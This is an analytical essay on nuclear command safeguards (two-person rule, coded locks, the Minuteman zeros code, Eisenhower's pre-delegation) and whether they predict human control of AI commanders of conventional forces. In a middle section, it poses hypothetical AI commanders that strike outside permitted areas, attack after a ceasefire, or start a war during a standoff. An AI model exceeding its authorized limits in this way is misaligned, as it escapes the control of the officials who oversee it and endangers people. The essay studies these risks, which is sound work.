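# Would nuclear-style safeguards against unauthorized use carry over to AI command of conventional forces?

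## Negative control, AI command and the question of transfer

The organizations that look after a state's nuclear weapons must ensure that the weapons work when the proper authority orders their use and that nobody uses them otherwise. *Negative control* means the devices, rules and habits that prevent unauthorized use, such as coded locks and a rule that nobody may handle a weapon alone. *Positive control* means the arrangements that ensure a valid order is carried out, such as radio links that survive an attack and crews who can recognize a genuine order.

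Some of these states have given up a good deal of readiness for the sake of negative control. Armed forces are building AI systems that propose targets to officers, and a later system might command conventional (non-nuclear) forces, deciding which tanks, ships and aircraft attack and where. If governments and their militaries fear unauthorized use enough to accept slower nuclear arsenals, they may also refuse to put such a system in command. How far to trust this prediction depends on how similar the two cases are.

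### The always/never dilemma

*The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the American version of the two demands. Crews must always be able to carry out a launch the president orders, whatever the conditions, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without the president's authority. Insiders call this the "always/never rule", according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, while scholars more often call it the "always/never dilemma". The political scientist Scott Sagan credits the phrase to a colleague, Peter Feaver, in a 1993 passage transcribed in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. Sagan argues there that political leaders had asked the impossible of the military. They wanted forces that could strike a huge range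 of Soviet targets at any hour, even after absorbing a nuclear attack, and they wanted no serious accident or unauthorized use, ever.

The two demands conflict because a step that guards against misuse can usually also delay or block a proper order. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, gives the example of close political supervision. If officials in the capital must approve each stage of readying the weapons, a rogue or frightened officer has little chance of launching one. But the same approvals slow the response to an attack, and an enemy may prevent any response by destroying the weapons or killing the officials first. Leaders who give priority to ensuring a response can use pre-delegation, which lets commanders act under stated conditions without further approval.

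*Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear operations. The instruction requires the armed services to estimate how likely crews are to receive a valid launch message and do everything needed to commit a weapon in time. That time includes decoding the message, authenticating it and unlocking the weapon. Authentication and unlocking are meant to ensure that weapons are "never" used without authorization, but a problem at either step can also prevent an authorized launch, which is "always" supposed to work.

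Both sides of the dilemma are matters of degree. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), the directive on the safety and control of American nuclear weapons, defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, without assurance that it will not happen. States therefore choose how much negative control to have, and their choices differ. Arceneaux sorts them by when leaders give commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons. Under "assertive control", which Arceneaux finds in China, leaders do this late in a crisis, and until then the state often stores its warheads separately from its missiles. As a result, the force may be unable to answer a first strike. Arceneaux finds that leaders in Russia and North Korea hand over the ability early in a crisis.

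Official American vocabulary does not line up neatly with these terms. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires whoever has custody of a weapon to secure it so that "positive control is maintained at all times". Here "positive control" means keeping hold of the weapon, which belongs mostly on the "never" side. Officials also use the term "use control", which covers both sides. The department's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) and the 2013 directive give it the same definition, which includes measures that allow authorized use and measures that prevent or delay unauthorized use. Hayes (2021), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) in Asia-Pacific*, distinguishes negative controls, which ensure that nobody ever uses nuclear weapons by mistake, from positive controls, which ensure that the weapons are always available for immediate use. This distinction matters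 for AI because the prediction is about how much of the "always" side an armed force will give up to strengthen the "never" side.

### Civilian control, the third demand

In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers describe a trilemma by adding a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons far more tightly than conventional ones. This demand is separate from preventing unauthorized use. If a general launches under authority that a president granted in advance, the launch is authorized, but a soldier rather than an elected leader has made the decision.

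American policy meets the demand by making the president the sole authority for nuclear use. *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats even that arrangement as precarious, since a president may make concessions to military expertise. Concentrating authority also worsens the always/never dilemma, because an enemy who kills or cuts off one person may prevent the whole arsenal from being used.

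Advice on conventional war, unlike nuclear war, tends to favor delegating decisions. Feaver and Geers quote Dave Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, who in 2014 urged leaders to "delegate engagement authority to the lowest possible level", to the people closest to the problem. If a government put an AI system in charge of a brigade, the system would mostly take over decisions that had been made by officers rather than the head of government. Whatever part of nuclear caution comes from the demand for civilian control will therefore be weaker in conventional war.

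Feaver and Geers faced a similar question of transfer in their 2017 chapter on what nuclear command can teach about cyber conflict. They concluded that the always/never dilemma would not apply to cyber weapons in quite the same way as to nuclear weapons. Cyber weapons posed no immediate threat of apocalyptic destruction on the nuclear scale. The United States was also under some form of cyber attack almost all the time, whereas its military had prepared for nuclear war but, apart from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, had not fought one.

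### Advising, steering and commanding

An AI system in a military force may advise a human, steer a weapon to its target, or command units. Arguments about one of these uses often don't apply to the others.

Several current American projects use AI to advise commanders. Such a system is advisory as long as a person chooses among the options it produces. The AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, includes Agent Network, a project for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.) At the launch, the department described AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, as a way to turn intelligence into options for commanders more quickly. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within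 seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports that aim and continuing concern about how to govern such agents.

A weapon that steers itself has the narrower job of finding and hitting a target after people decide to send it. Debate about such weapons is largely about whether a person is *in the loop*, and must approve each attack, or *on the loop*, and can stop attacks but doesn't have to approve them.

An *AI commander* decides which units act, where and against what. Chen reports in *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* that researchers at a college of China's National Defence University built a virtual commander and gave it supreme authority in computer war games that involve every branch of the Chinese military. They published the work in May 2024. The system is not allowed to leave the laboratory because China forbids AI to lead its armed forces, and only the Communist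 Party's Central Military Commission may mobilize them. China already treats steering machines differently from commanding forces. Chen writes that Chinese drones and robotic dogs in forward units are gaining freedom to move and fire, while people keep command at headquarters.

The Chinese military also separates advice from command, at least in print. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched the official *People's Liberation Army Daily* for articles that explicitly leave the final decision, or the responsibility for it, with a human commander, and found 45 from 2018 and 153 from 2025. The articles' usual reasoning is that only a human can bear responsibility for war. Lim cautions that keyword counts from an official newspaper can show that the institution has repeatedly endorsed a position, but not what officers privately believe. Lim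 also suspects that Xi Jinping, after purging most of the senior command, hopes AI will make up for the loss. If so, the public commitment to human command is already under strain.

The prediction about keeping humans in place concerns AI command. An AI adviser has no authority to exceed, although it differs less from a commander when an officer approves options as fast as the machine produces them. A self-steering weapon can exceed its authority only with the force it carries, whereas an AI commander can send a whole formation beyond its orders. Cortino and Murphy find a lack of norms on "autonomous" command and control, by which they mean a system that executes operations without human input. They note that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to keep any decision on nuclear use in human hands, but that agreement does not cover conventional command.

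### Unauthorized use when the weapon is ordinary

For nuclear weapons, Arceneaux distinguishes accidental use, an unintended launch caused by mishandling or poor design, from unauthorized use, in which the people who hold the weapons use them without approval from the political leadership. An officer might deliberately go around the chain of command, or might fire without asking because the position is about to fall and the weapons would be lost. The test is fairly simple, since any use is unauthorized unless someone with the authority to order nuclear use has ordered it.

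Conventional forces at war routinely fire without asking the head of government. They have standing authority to use force within limits, which their superiors set partly through *rules of engagement*, orders stating when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons. Unauthorized use in conventional war therefore means force beyond what the chain of command has authorized, and recognizing it requires knowing those limits.

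Suppose that an AI commander is authorized to attack enemy forces only east of a river. Artillery on the west bank is shelling its units, so it sends aircraft across to destroy the guns. The strike may be tactically sound, but it is outside the permitted area. Or suppose that two governments agree to a ceasefire from noon. The AI commander attacks at one o'clock, either because it has lost its link to headquarters or because it classes an enemy supply convoy as a breach of the terms.

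The most serious case begins in peacetime, when an AI commander has authority to defend a group of ships during a standoff. It classifies approaching aircraft as the start of an attack and orders strikes on the airfields they came from. The strikes put two countries at war without either government having decided on it.

Many bad outcomes do not meet the definition of unauthorized use. Lim mentions Chinese military articles warning that a model with skewed training data may direct fire at secondary targets. If those targets lie within the commander's orders, firing on them is a damaging mistake, but the commander had the authority to make it. By contrast, a system that carries out an order forged by an enemy hacker uses force without authority, even if it follows the order exactly. The definition does not depend on what the machine intended, which makes it easier to apply, since intention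 is much harder to establish for an AI system than for an officer.

### The argument under test

The prediction rests on a short argument.

1. Militaries prefer to prevent unauthorized nuclear use, even at a cost in readiness.
2. An AI commander of conventional forces creates a risk of unauthorized use.
3. So militaries will keep humans in command of conventional forces.

This is a forecast of what armed forces will do, so someone could agree with it and still think it wise to keep humans in command.

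In step 1, the preference belongs to militaries, but Sagan, like Feaver and Geers, describes demands that political authorities made of militaries, so it is unclear whose preference it was. The preference also varies in strength. Feaver and Geers call the American system an ongoing set of compromises, and Arceneaux's early-crisis states make a different trade-off from China's. Human commanders sometimes exceed their orders, so step 2 has to mean that the risk of an AI commander doing so is larger, or is of a kind that armed forces find harder to accept.

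The inference to step 3 is the weakest part of the argument. Step 1 is about nuclear weapons and step 2 is about conventional forces, and neither step connects the two. The argument works only if militaries object to unauthorized force in general, or if whatever made them so cautious about nuclear weapons also applies when an AI system commands conventional forces. There are four reasons to doubt that either condition holds.

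Nuclear weapons may be unique, with their own custodians, codes and laws, so we may learn little from them about how armed forces treat everything else. An unauthorized conventional attack will usually do far less harm than a nuclear detonation, and militaries may accept some risk of one to fight better. Battle may also become too fast for people to direct, as Lacey (2026) expects in *Humanity's Last Order* if artificial general intelligence pushes war beyond the speed of human thought. The nuclear taboo, the widely shared belief that any use of nuclear weapons is wrong and not merely unwise, has no obvious counterpart for conventional weapons or for the machines that might command them.

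## How nuclear negative control works and who imposed it

An American nuclear order begins with the president. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase, the "football", which holds equipment for calling a command center, usually the one in the Pentagon, and a short menu of prepared strikes. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes the steps that follow. The president proves his or her identity with a code on a plastic card, the "biscuit". Officers at the center turn the decision into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. It contains the strike plan, the launch time, codes that show the order is genuine, and codes that unlock the missiles. The message can go out within a minute.

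Launch crews check the authentication codes against a sealed card from a locked safe, enter the unlock codes and turn their keys at the set time. Land-based missiles can fire as little as two minutes after the crews receive the order and submarine missiles after about fifteen, and nobody can recall a missile after launch.

### Checks on the order

Authentication guards against forged orders, whether from an enemy on the radio or an officer without the authority to give them. It can also block a genuine order if a president loses the codes, as Bill Clinton reportedly did for months. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw out his code card with his clothes, and the FBI later recovered it from the trash.

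Authentication also assumes that the person it identifies will decide well, since it establishes who gave the order and not whether the order makes sense. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, called for major changes to restrain a president who wanted to strike first without apparent cause. (Bruce Blair was a missile launch officer who became a leading researcher on nuclear command.)

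The two-person rule, under which nobody may carry out a critical step with a nuclear weapon alone, is meant to stop a rogue officer. In the missile fields it works at two levels. Two officers staff each launch control center, and both must turn keys. Five such crews share a squadron of 50 missiles, and a launch takes the "votes" of two crews, so two officers conspiring in the same bunker cannot launch. Two votes are also enough, so the missiles would still launch if the other three crews refused or were dead. Because it guards against both a rogue crew and the loss of most crews, this arrangement is about as close as the system comes to escaping the always/never dilemma. On a submarine, a launch reportedly takes four people, including the captain.

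The two-person rule requires many people, because every post needs two trained officers awake around the clock. It assumes that they will watch each other and won't collude. It also works badly if one of them knows how to defeat the weapon's locks. The Department of Defense therefore bars anyone with "Sigma 14" access, which covers information on a weapon's possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, from two-person teams that could reach a weapon.

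Screening is supposed to keep unstable or disloyal people out of nuclear weapons posts. The services vet the people who work with the weapons and keep monitoring them, and each disqualification loses the services a trained person. The method depends on supervisors noticing trouble and on people being honest about themselves and their colleagues. *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a failure of this method in 2014. Air Force investigators found 11 missile officers guilty of using cocaine and ecstasy, then discovered that 34 had been cheating on their monthly certification exams. The Air Force eventually decertified 92.

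### Checks on the weapon

For some years after 1945, the main barrier to misuse of nuclear weapons was that soldiers did not have them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of the weapons to a civilian commission, and the armed forces could get one only if the president told the commission to hand it over. Custody mattered because the bombs had no locks, so anyone who held one could set it off.

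In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal pressed President Truman to give the military custody of atomic bombs. Truman refused, Knight-Boyle recounts, because he did not want "to have some dashing lieutenant colonel decide" when to drop one. Truman told a meeting that month that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" and that the government had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon.

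Separate custody protects against theft from a military base as well as against a rash officer, but it delays the use of weapons. The delay mattered little while the force was slow anyway. In the late 1940s the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and later the land-based missiles, planned on 40 to 45 days to get ready for war. By 1957 it planned on two hours, which left little time for a handover from civilian guards. By the end of the 1950s the armed forces held most of the stockpile. Crews had once inserted the nuclear core shortly before use, but newer weapons came with the core sealed inside, so a unit that held the bomb had a complete weapon.

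A permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps a weapon from being armed, restores some of the control that custody used to provide. Arceneaux describes such locks as a way to separate administrative control of a weapon from physical possession. A unit can have the bomb on its aircraft and still be unable to use it. The first locks used three-digit combinations. Later ones take six or twelve digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses.

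The designers worried more that someone would bypass the lock than that they would guess its code. In 1961 scientists at Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, set out to build a weapon that disables itself when anyone tampers with its lock, and by 1964 they had shown that the approach worked. A weapon disabled this way has to go back to the factory.

These locks guard against theft, seizure by an ally and misuse by the unit that holds the weapon. They require little trust in that unit but a great deal in whoever keeps the codes, and a unit that cannot receive its code cannot use its weapon. According to War on the Rocks, the locks mainly protect weapons in storage and transit, and technicians unlock the warheads for silo and submarine missiles before fitting them. After that, a separate coded device in the launch system has to prevent an unauthorized launch. People often call both devices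 permissive action links, which has confused the debate about the Minuteman missile.

Codes don't protect against accidents such as fires and plane crashes. In 1961 a B-52 bomber crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the accident triggered all but one of the safety mechanisms in one of its bombs. Engineers design weapons to fail safe in accidents. Some critical parts are deliberately weak, so that heat destroys them before they can help fire the weapon. Sensors keep the warhead inert unless it goes through the physical sequence of a real flight, such as a missile's acceleration followed by free fall. These sensors also make it harder for a thief who has the warhead but not the missile to detonate it. Engineers have to anticipate an accident to design protection against it. The National Security Archive obtained a history by a former official of Sandia, another weapons laboratory, that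 describes years of work on the danger that severe accidents could detonate the sealed weapons.

A safety device can also make a weapon "fail impotent", as Feaver (2017) put it in Senate testimony, *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*. One early device was a wire in the core of the W47 submarine missile warhead. The wire had to be removed before the weapon could work, but after some time in storage it tended to break during removal. For a while, much of the submarine fleet carried defective warheads.

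Feaver told the senators that in nuclear control "hardware is trumped by software, and software is trumped by wetware". Hardware is the lock, software is the set of rules about who holds the code, and wetware is the people. For decades, leaders could have taken people out of the launch sequence altogether, but Feaver says every generation of leaders has seen that as extremely foolish, because people can catch errors as well as make them. Feaver also warned of a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions, which may even leave a unit unable to do its job, give the unit more reason to find work-arounds that its superiors don't know about.

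### Who asked for the locks

Most of the requests for these controls came from civilians, but General Curtis LeMay was a major exception. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, October 1958) proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and making more use of environmental sensors. Fred Iklé worked at RAND, then an Air Force think tank. He later recalled, in an account that appears in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion*, that the study also recommended having two people in charge of critical controls at all times. According to Iklé, LeMay heard about the work and ordered the Air Force to carry out every recommendation. LeMay was not considered timid, and he had built Strategic Air Command (SAC) into a force that could go to war within hours.

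If Iklé is right, the two-person rule and the coded lock both had a sponsor at the top of the Air Force, the service most focused on nuclear weapons. But this is one man's memory of his own success, and the Air Force treated the two measures differently. It could enforce a two-person rule with its own people, within its own chain of command. A coded lock in effect gives someone else control over part of the weapon, and the services were much less keen on that.

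The decisive push for coded locks came from Congress. Its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected American weapons at allied bases in Europe and found fully armed bombs on aircraft with foreign pilots in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine. When the sentry at a German airfield said he would shoot the pilot if the plane started to take off, Harold Agnew, a physicist with the inspectors, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

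President Kennedy read the committee's report in 1961 and halted the dispersal of weapons to allies, and Sandia began urgently developing the locks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had objected that no single device could be expected to increase both safety and readiness, and said the weapons in Europe were "adequately safe, within the limits of the operational requirements imposed ...". Blair (2014), reviewing Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, judged that the perceived need for usable weapons typically overrode concern for safety throughout the period. The lock was first called a "prescribed action link", but its backers changed "prescribed" to "permissive", hoping the military would find the name more acceptable.

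Officers dropped their opposition to the locks when they saw that in a crisis they could disperse locked weapons away from the bases an enemy would hit first and still control their use. But in 1974, during a dispute between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the secretary of defense learned that many of the shorter-range weapons still had no coded locks. Installing the rest took about two more years.

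The Navy's missile submarines began patrols in 1960, and until 1997 their crews could physically launch without a code from outside. The Navy reasonably argued that a submarine is unlikely to be captured at sea, that no foreign personnel handle its weapons, and that getting messages to it is hard. It relied instead on a procedure that required several keys and the participation of most of the crew.

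Yet the rules already required crews to have an order before launching. A submarine that lost its communications "must sit out the war", in the words of a critical 1988 article from the U.S. Naval Institute. The coded device therefore prevented crews from launching without an order, which they were already forbidden to do, but it also added one more code that had to arrive intact.

A commission under the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick recommended coded control devices for Trident submarines in 1992, after the Cold War ended, when any loss of readiness mattered least. The Department of Defense's *DOD Review Recommends Reduction in Nuclear Force* (1994) called for the devices on all nuclear weapon systems, including submarines, by 1997. The Department of Defense (1995) listed the Trident device among the commission's unfinished recommendations.

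### The Minuteman codes

The Air Force had considered unauthorized launch before Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, went on alert in October 1962. Papers of the Fletcher Committee (2016), which met in August 1961, list an Air Force study group on Minuteman "Flexibility and Safety" and a directive to Boeing and others on protection against unauthorized launch.

Planning against unauthorized use did not always prevent lapses in a crisis. Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes how crews at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rushed the first missiles onto alert during the Cuban missile crisis. They kept launch equipment and codes together that the rules would have kept apart, which made it physically possible for one person to launch a missile. Sagan was testing whether well-run organizations can make hazardous technology safe, and the nuclear record left him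 pessimistic. Units improvised under pressure and had reasons to hide their mistakes afterwards.

Blair (2004) wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* that Strategic Air Command had quietly set the locks on its Minuteman missiles to all zeros and that everyone knew the combination. The launch checklist, he wrote, told crews to make sure that nobody had dialed in anything but zeros. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, believed he had personally seen to it that the Minuteman force had these special locks. When Blair told him about the zeros, McNamara was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged". According to the National Park Service, Blair served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974 and was a launch officer for ten Minuteman missiles, with backup responsibility for 40 more.

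When the story spread in 2013, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon about it. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the Pentagon's answer that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable", or unlock, a Minuteman missile. In the same reply, which Commonplace Facts (2020) also quotes, the Pentagon explained that a crew must first enable a missile and two separate control centers must then command the launch, with codes that neither center stores.

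Blair (2015) responded by citing the Air Force's own manuals. In the June 1973 edition, the code switches on the enabling panel are set to 00000000 "under normal conditions". The launch checklist includes a step for turning the panel's switch to "enable" but no step for entering a code. The March 1978 edition is the first to include a code-entry step.

Blair also quoted SAC's official history for 1977 on a program called Rivet Save. SAC wanted to save money by cutting the number of crews. The remaining crews would be on duty more often, so SAC proposed letting one officer sleep during a shift, which meant relaxing the two-person rule. Blair says crews had already been sleeping on duty and the Air Force had tolerated it. To compensate for relaxing the rule, SAC decided to end each center's "independent launch capability by removing the launch enable code". Crews would then receive the code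 only with a launch order.

That passage almost settles the narrow question in Blair's favor. SAC could not have removed the code from the launch centers in 1977 unless it had been there before, and crews who have the code need nothing from outside to unlock their missiles. The Air Force would hardly help its case by arguing that the eight zeros were a default setting and not a code.

Blair's explanation of the motive is less well supported. He says SAC chose zeros because it feared a delayed launch more than an unauthorized one, but the manuals confirm the setting without giving a reason for it. Blair also wrote in 2004 that SAC "activated" the locks in 1977, and in 2015 that it replaced the panels. These descriptions leave some doubt about whether officers had defeated a finished safeguard or delayed installing one.

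Even with the zeros, a single officer could not start a war, because a launch still took two crews. But the system lacked the barrier that would have stopped two crews acting together, or terrorists who had seized two control centers.

The official history gives the sleeping crew member as the reason for the new lock, though Blair had been pressing the Air Force and Congress about the terrorist danger since 1974, which may also have helped. SAC accepted a lock that let it run the missile force with fewer people, much as officers in Europe had accepted locks that let them move their weapons around.

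### Imposed, then adopted?

Feaver's book *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) treats the control of American nuclear weapons as a problem of civil-military relations, in which civilians decide how far to trust officers with the bomb. Arceneaux, who compares several countries, likewise concludes that tight control typically results from political distrust of the military. The American record mostly fits. Truman kept the bombs away from officers, Congress pushed for the locks in Europe, and it took a commission to get them onto submarines. LeMay fits less well. It would be more accurate to say that American civilians preferred negative control and the armed forces accepted it, sometimes slowly and sometimes for their own reasons.

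This weakens the prediction about AI command, which started from what militaries prefer. If civilians supplied much of the pressure for nuclear controls, military culture alone may not keep humans in charge of conventional forces. Someone outside the services would also have to see the danger and have the means to act on it. Civilians at first had custody of the nuclear bombs. They also had a congressional committee devoted to atomic energy and laboratories that could build a lock the services had not asked for. Few civilians take as much interest in how conventional units receive their orders.

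Officers might still keep AI out of command, more to preserve their own control than to prevent unauthorized use. They disliked coded locks partly because the locks took control away from them, and an AI commander would take away much more. The prediction that officers will keep AI out of command could therefore come true even if the argument based on unauthorized use were wrong.

A defender of the original argument can reply that it matters little who started the practice if officers now believe in it, and there is some evidence that they do. The Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* dates its basic standards for nuclear safety and control to 1960, before Kennedy's intervention, and quotes an official saying that "our community took ownership" of the latest revision, which took effect in December 2024 (Department of Defense, 2024). Robert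 Kehler, a general who once led US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that the country gave up pre-delegation because "the risks outweighed the benefits". US Air Force doctrine calls nuclear weapons safety "paramount" and makes commanders responsible for having the right safeguards in place.

But an organization's account of its own values is weak evidence, and the Air Force's conduct has been mixed. Blair cites an Air Force list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, some of them deliberate violations of safety rules. However, airmen reported the incidents, and the Air Force itself removed the 92 missile officers in 2014, which suggests that the profession cares about its standards.

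Paul Davis, a former defense official, describes a longer decline in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* (2019). Investment stopped after the Cold War, and questions arose about standards and competence. After a series of embarrassing blunders, Defense Secretary Robert Gates dismissed both the Air Force's top general and its civilian head in 2008. Davis wants the military to "re-establish and enforce the zero-tolerance mindset". His wording implies that officers once had this mindset but did not keep it without enforcement.

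The adopted safeguards also have written limits. A Department of Defense manual requires "maximum nuclear weapons surety, consistent with operational requirements", which is close to what the Joint Chiefs said when arguing against the locks. Officers seem to have accepted the safeguards as part of the job while still believing that the mission sets their limits.

It is also unclear whether the habit extends beyond nuclear weapons. Air Force doctrine puts safety first because of the weapons' destructive potential and because unauthorized or accidental use might lead to war. The first reason hardly applies to an AI commander of conventional forces, but the second does apply in a case like the naval standoff described earlier, and an officer who took that risk seriously would have grounds to object.

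## Where nuclear negative control was loosened for battlefield weapons

Truman kept atomic bombs away from officers because he did not want them deciding when to use one. Less than eight years later, Dwight Eisenhower gave some officers that decision. In April 1956 he authorized air defense commanders to fire nuclear weapons at attacking bombers without asking him first, and in 1957 he approved a broader authorization. These grants help test the argument about AI command because the weapons were still nuclear but the kind of battle was different. Leaders relaxed control most where the fighting looked most like ordinary combat, so the fact that a weapon was nuclear does not by itself explain why they insisted on tight control elsewhere.

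### Nuclear weapons against bombers

In 1955 a government panel under James Killian, the president of MIT, proposed that nuclear warheads become "the major armament" of American air defense. Anti-aircraft weapons had trouble hitting fast, high-flying planes, and a nuclear blast could destroy a bomber even if the missile was well off target. The panel also wanted the military to have "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads", as the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) recounts. Defenders would need to fire as soon as they identified the bombers, while the planes were still far from their targets, and might not have time to get the president's permission.

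The panel expected little harm on the ground because the warheads were small by nuclear standards and would explode at high altitude. It estimated that firing all of them would release about as much energy as a single strategic weapon. In July 1957 an interceptor fired a Genie, a nuclear air-to-air rocket, which exploded 18,000 feet above five Air Force officers who had volunteered to stand underneath.

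Feaver and Geers give another reason why air defense was the easiest case. Defensive warheads would explode mostly over the United States and Canada, while offensive ones would explode on enemy territory and greatly increase the pressure to escalate, so an unauthorized defensive shot was less likely to start a nuclear war.

The public raised few objections when the Pentagon announced the deployment in early 1957, and *The Heyday of Nuclear Air Defense*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that major newspapers and elected officials widely approved. The advance authority was supposed to be secret, but General Earle Partridge, who ran continental air defense, described it to a news magazine that September, saying commanders would probably be "on the phone talking to people when the thing went off". By 1961 air defense weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal, so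 this was a large exception to presidential control.

Delegated authority was also hard to reverse, because the military had built its air defenses around it and could not easily fight without it. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the plan for defending Florida allowed only conventional explosives. General John Gerhart, the air defense commander, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether the plan overrode the standing nuclear authority. They confirmed that forces around Florida were to stay non-nuclear unless events elsewhere pointed to a wider attack. But most units with the Nike-Hercules, the Army's main anti-aircraft missile, had few or no conventional warheads. A check found two conventional warheads at each of 34 sites. The battalion that moved to Florida carried them on all 72 of its missiles, but most units elsewhere could hardly have obeyed a similar order.

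### Who could act without the president

Eisenhower's authorization of May 22, 1957 went beyond air defense. According to *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a 1958 analysis by Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, it authorized commanders to use nuclear weapons against an attack on the United States from the sea, in defense of American forces abroad, and in retaliation for a nuclear attack on the country. The authorization had no effect until the Defense Department wrote detailed instructions, the State Department agreed to them and the president approved them, which took until late 1959.

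The authority went to the heads of the largest commands, including Strategic Air Command and the forces in Europe and the Atlantic. The 1957 text allowed it to pass further down where necessary, but not below the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces. Eisenhower was reluctant to delegate even that far down. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) quotes his remark that giving the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". In December 1958 he worried that a top commander might pass it on without presidential approval to someone such as the head of the Seventh Army in Europe. He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that nobody else had seen them.

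Commanders could use nuclear weapons on their own authority only if there was no time to get a decision from the president or a successor, or no way to reach one. The attack had to be a major assault that endangered American territory or large American forces. Overseas, commanders also had to respect agreements with the host government. Their authority ended as soon as they could reach the president. In the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the Joint Chiefs told each commander to make sure nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation".

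These were in effect rules of engagement for nuclear weapons, and Lay found problems in a draft. The draft gave a single submarine trying to slip into a major American port as an example of an attack, although the definition required a major assault. It let commanders assume that an unidentified attacker belonged to the Soviet bloc or China, but Lay wondered whether it might come from a Middle Eastern country. It allowed commanders defending their forces to strike attacking units inside Soviet territory, which could amount to retaliation if they used long-range weapons. Anyone who set limits for an AI commander would have to settle questions like these before the fighting started.

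President Johnson approved updated instructions in March 1964. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, summarized them that September in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*. Without contacting the president, commanders could use nuclear weapons to stop an air or space attack on the United States, or an imminent missile attack from the sea, if the delay would make the attack impossible to stop. They had to make every effort to reach the president before retaliating for a nuclear attack on the country or responding to a major assault on American forces overseas.

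A general whose army was collapsing in Germany might have had very little time, and the rule for forces overseas made some allowance for this by requiring only efforts to reach the president that were "consistent with the preservation of his command". But he still had to try, while an air defense commander could decide that trying would take too long. So time pressure alone does not explain why air defense commanders had more freedom. Bundy linked the difference to Eisenhower's belief that the decision was "a very much less serious matter" when nuclear weapons would hit only military forces.

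This is some evidence against the prediction about AI command. If leaders relaxed their control of nuclear weapons where they expected the damage to be military and remote from civilians, they have even less reason to insist on nuclear-style control of tanks and aircraft. However, pre-delegation widened what counted as authorized use and did not mean that leaders tolerated unauthorized use. They accepted a greater risk that someone would exceed the authorization, and they gave the authority to a few senior officers whom Eisenhower trusted. He asked the Pentagon to brief these officers so that all were "of one mind as to the letter and the spirit" of the instructions. The episode is therefore good evidence that leaders will let someone else decide when to fire, but much weaker evidence that they would let a machine decide.

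### How the authority narrowed

From Eisenhower's presidency to Gerald Ford's, up to seven three- and four-star commanders could launch nuclear weapons on their own authority, according to Feaver and Geers. Some interpreted this authority broadly. Curtis LeMay told a presidential commission in 1957 that if the Soviets were massing planes for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. That would have been a first strike, not a response to an attack while the president was out of reach. Yet LeMay also sponsored the new safeguards, according to Iklé, so an officer can favor strict controls against unauthorized use by subordinates while wanting discretion for himself.

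Johnson hid the arrangement from the public. During the 1964 election campaign he said that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy warned him that the statement left him open "to the charge of deception", but Johnson did not correct it.

In October 1968 Johnson's advisers asked him to change the instructions, by then code-named Furtherance. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) reports that under the existing version, commanders were to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. This applied even if only one of them had attacked, and even if the attack was accidental or conventional. Bundy's summary four years earlier had mentioned a strategic strike only against the Soviet Union, and only in retaliation for a nuclear attack.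 The declassified papers do not explain the difference.

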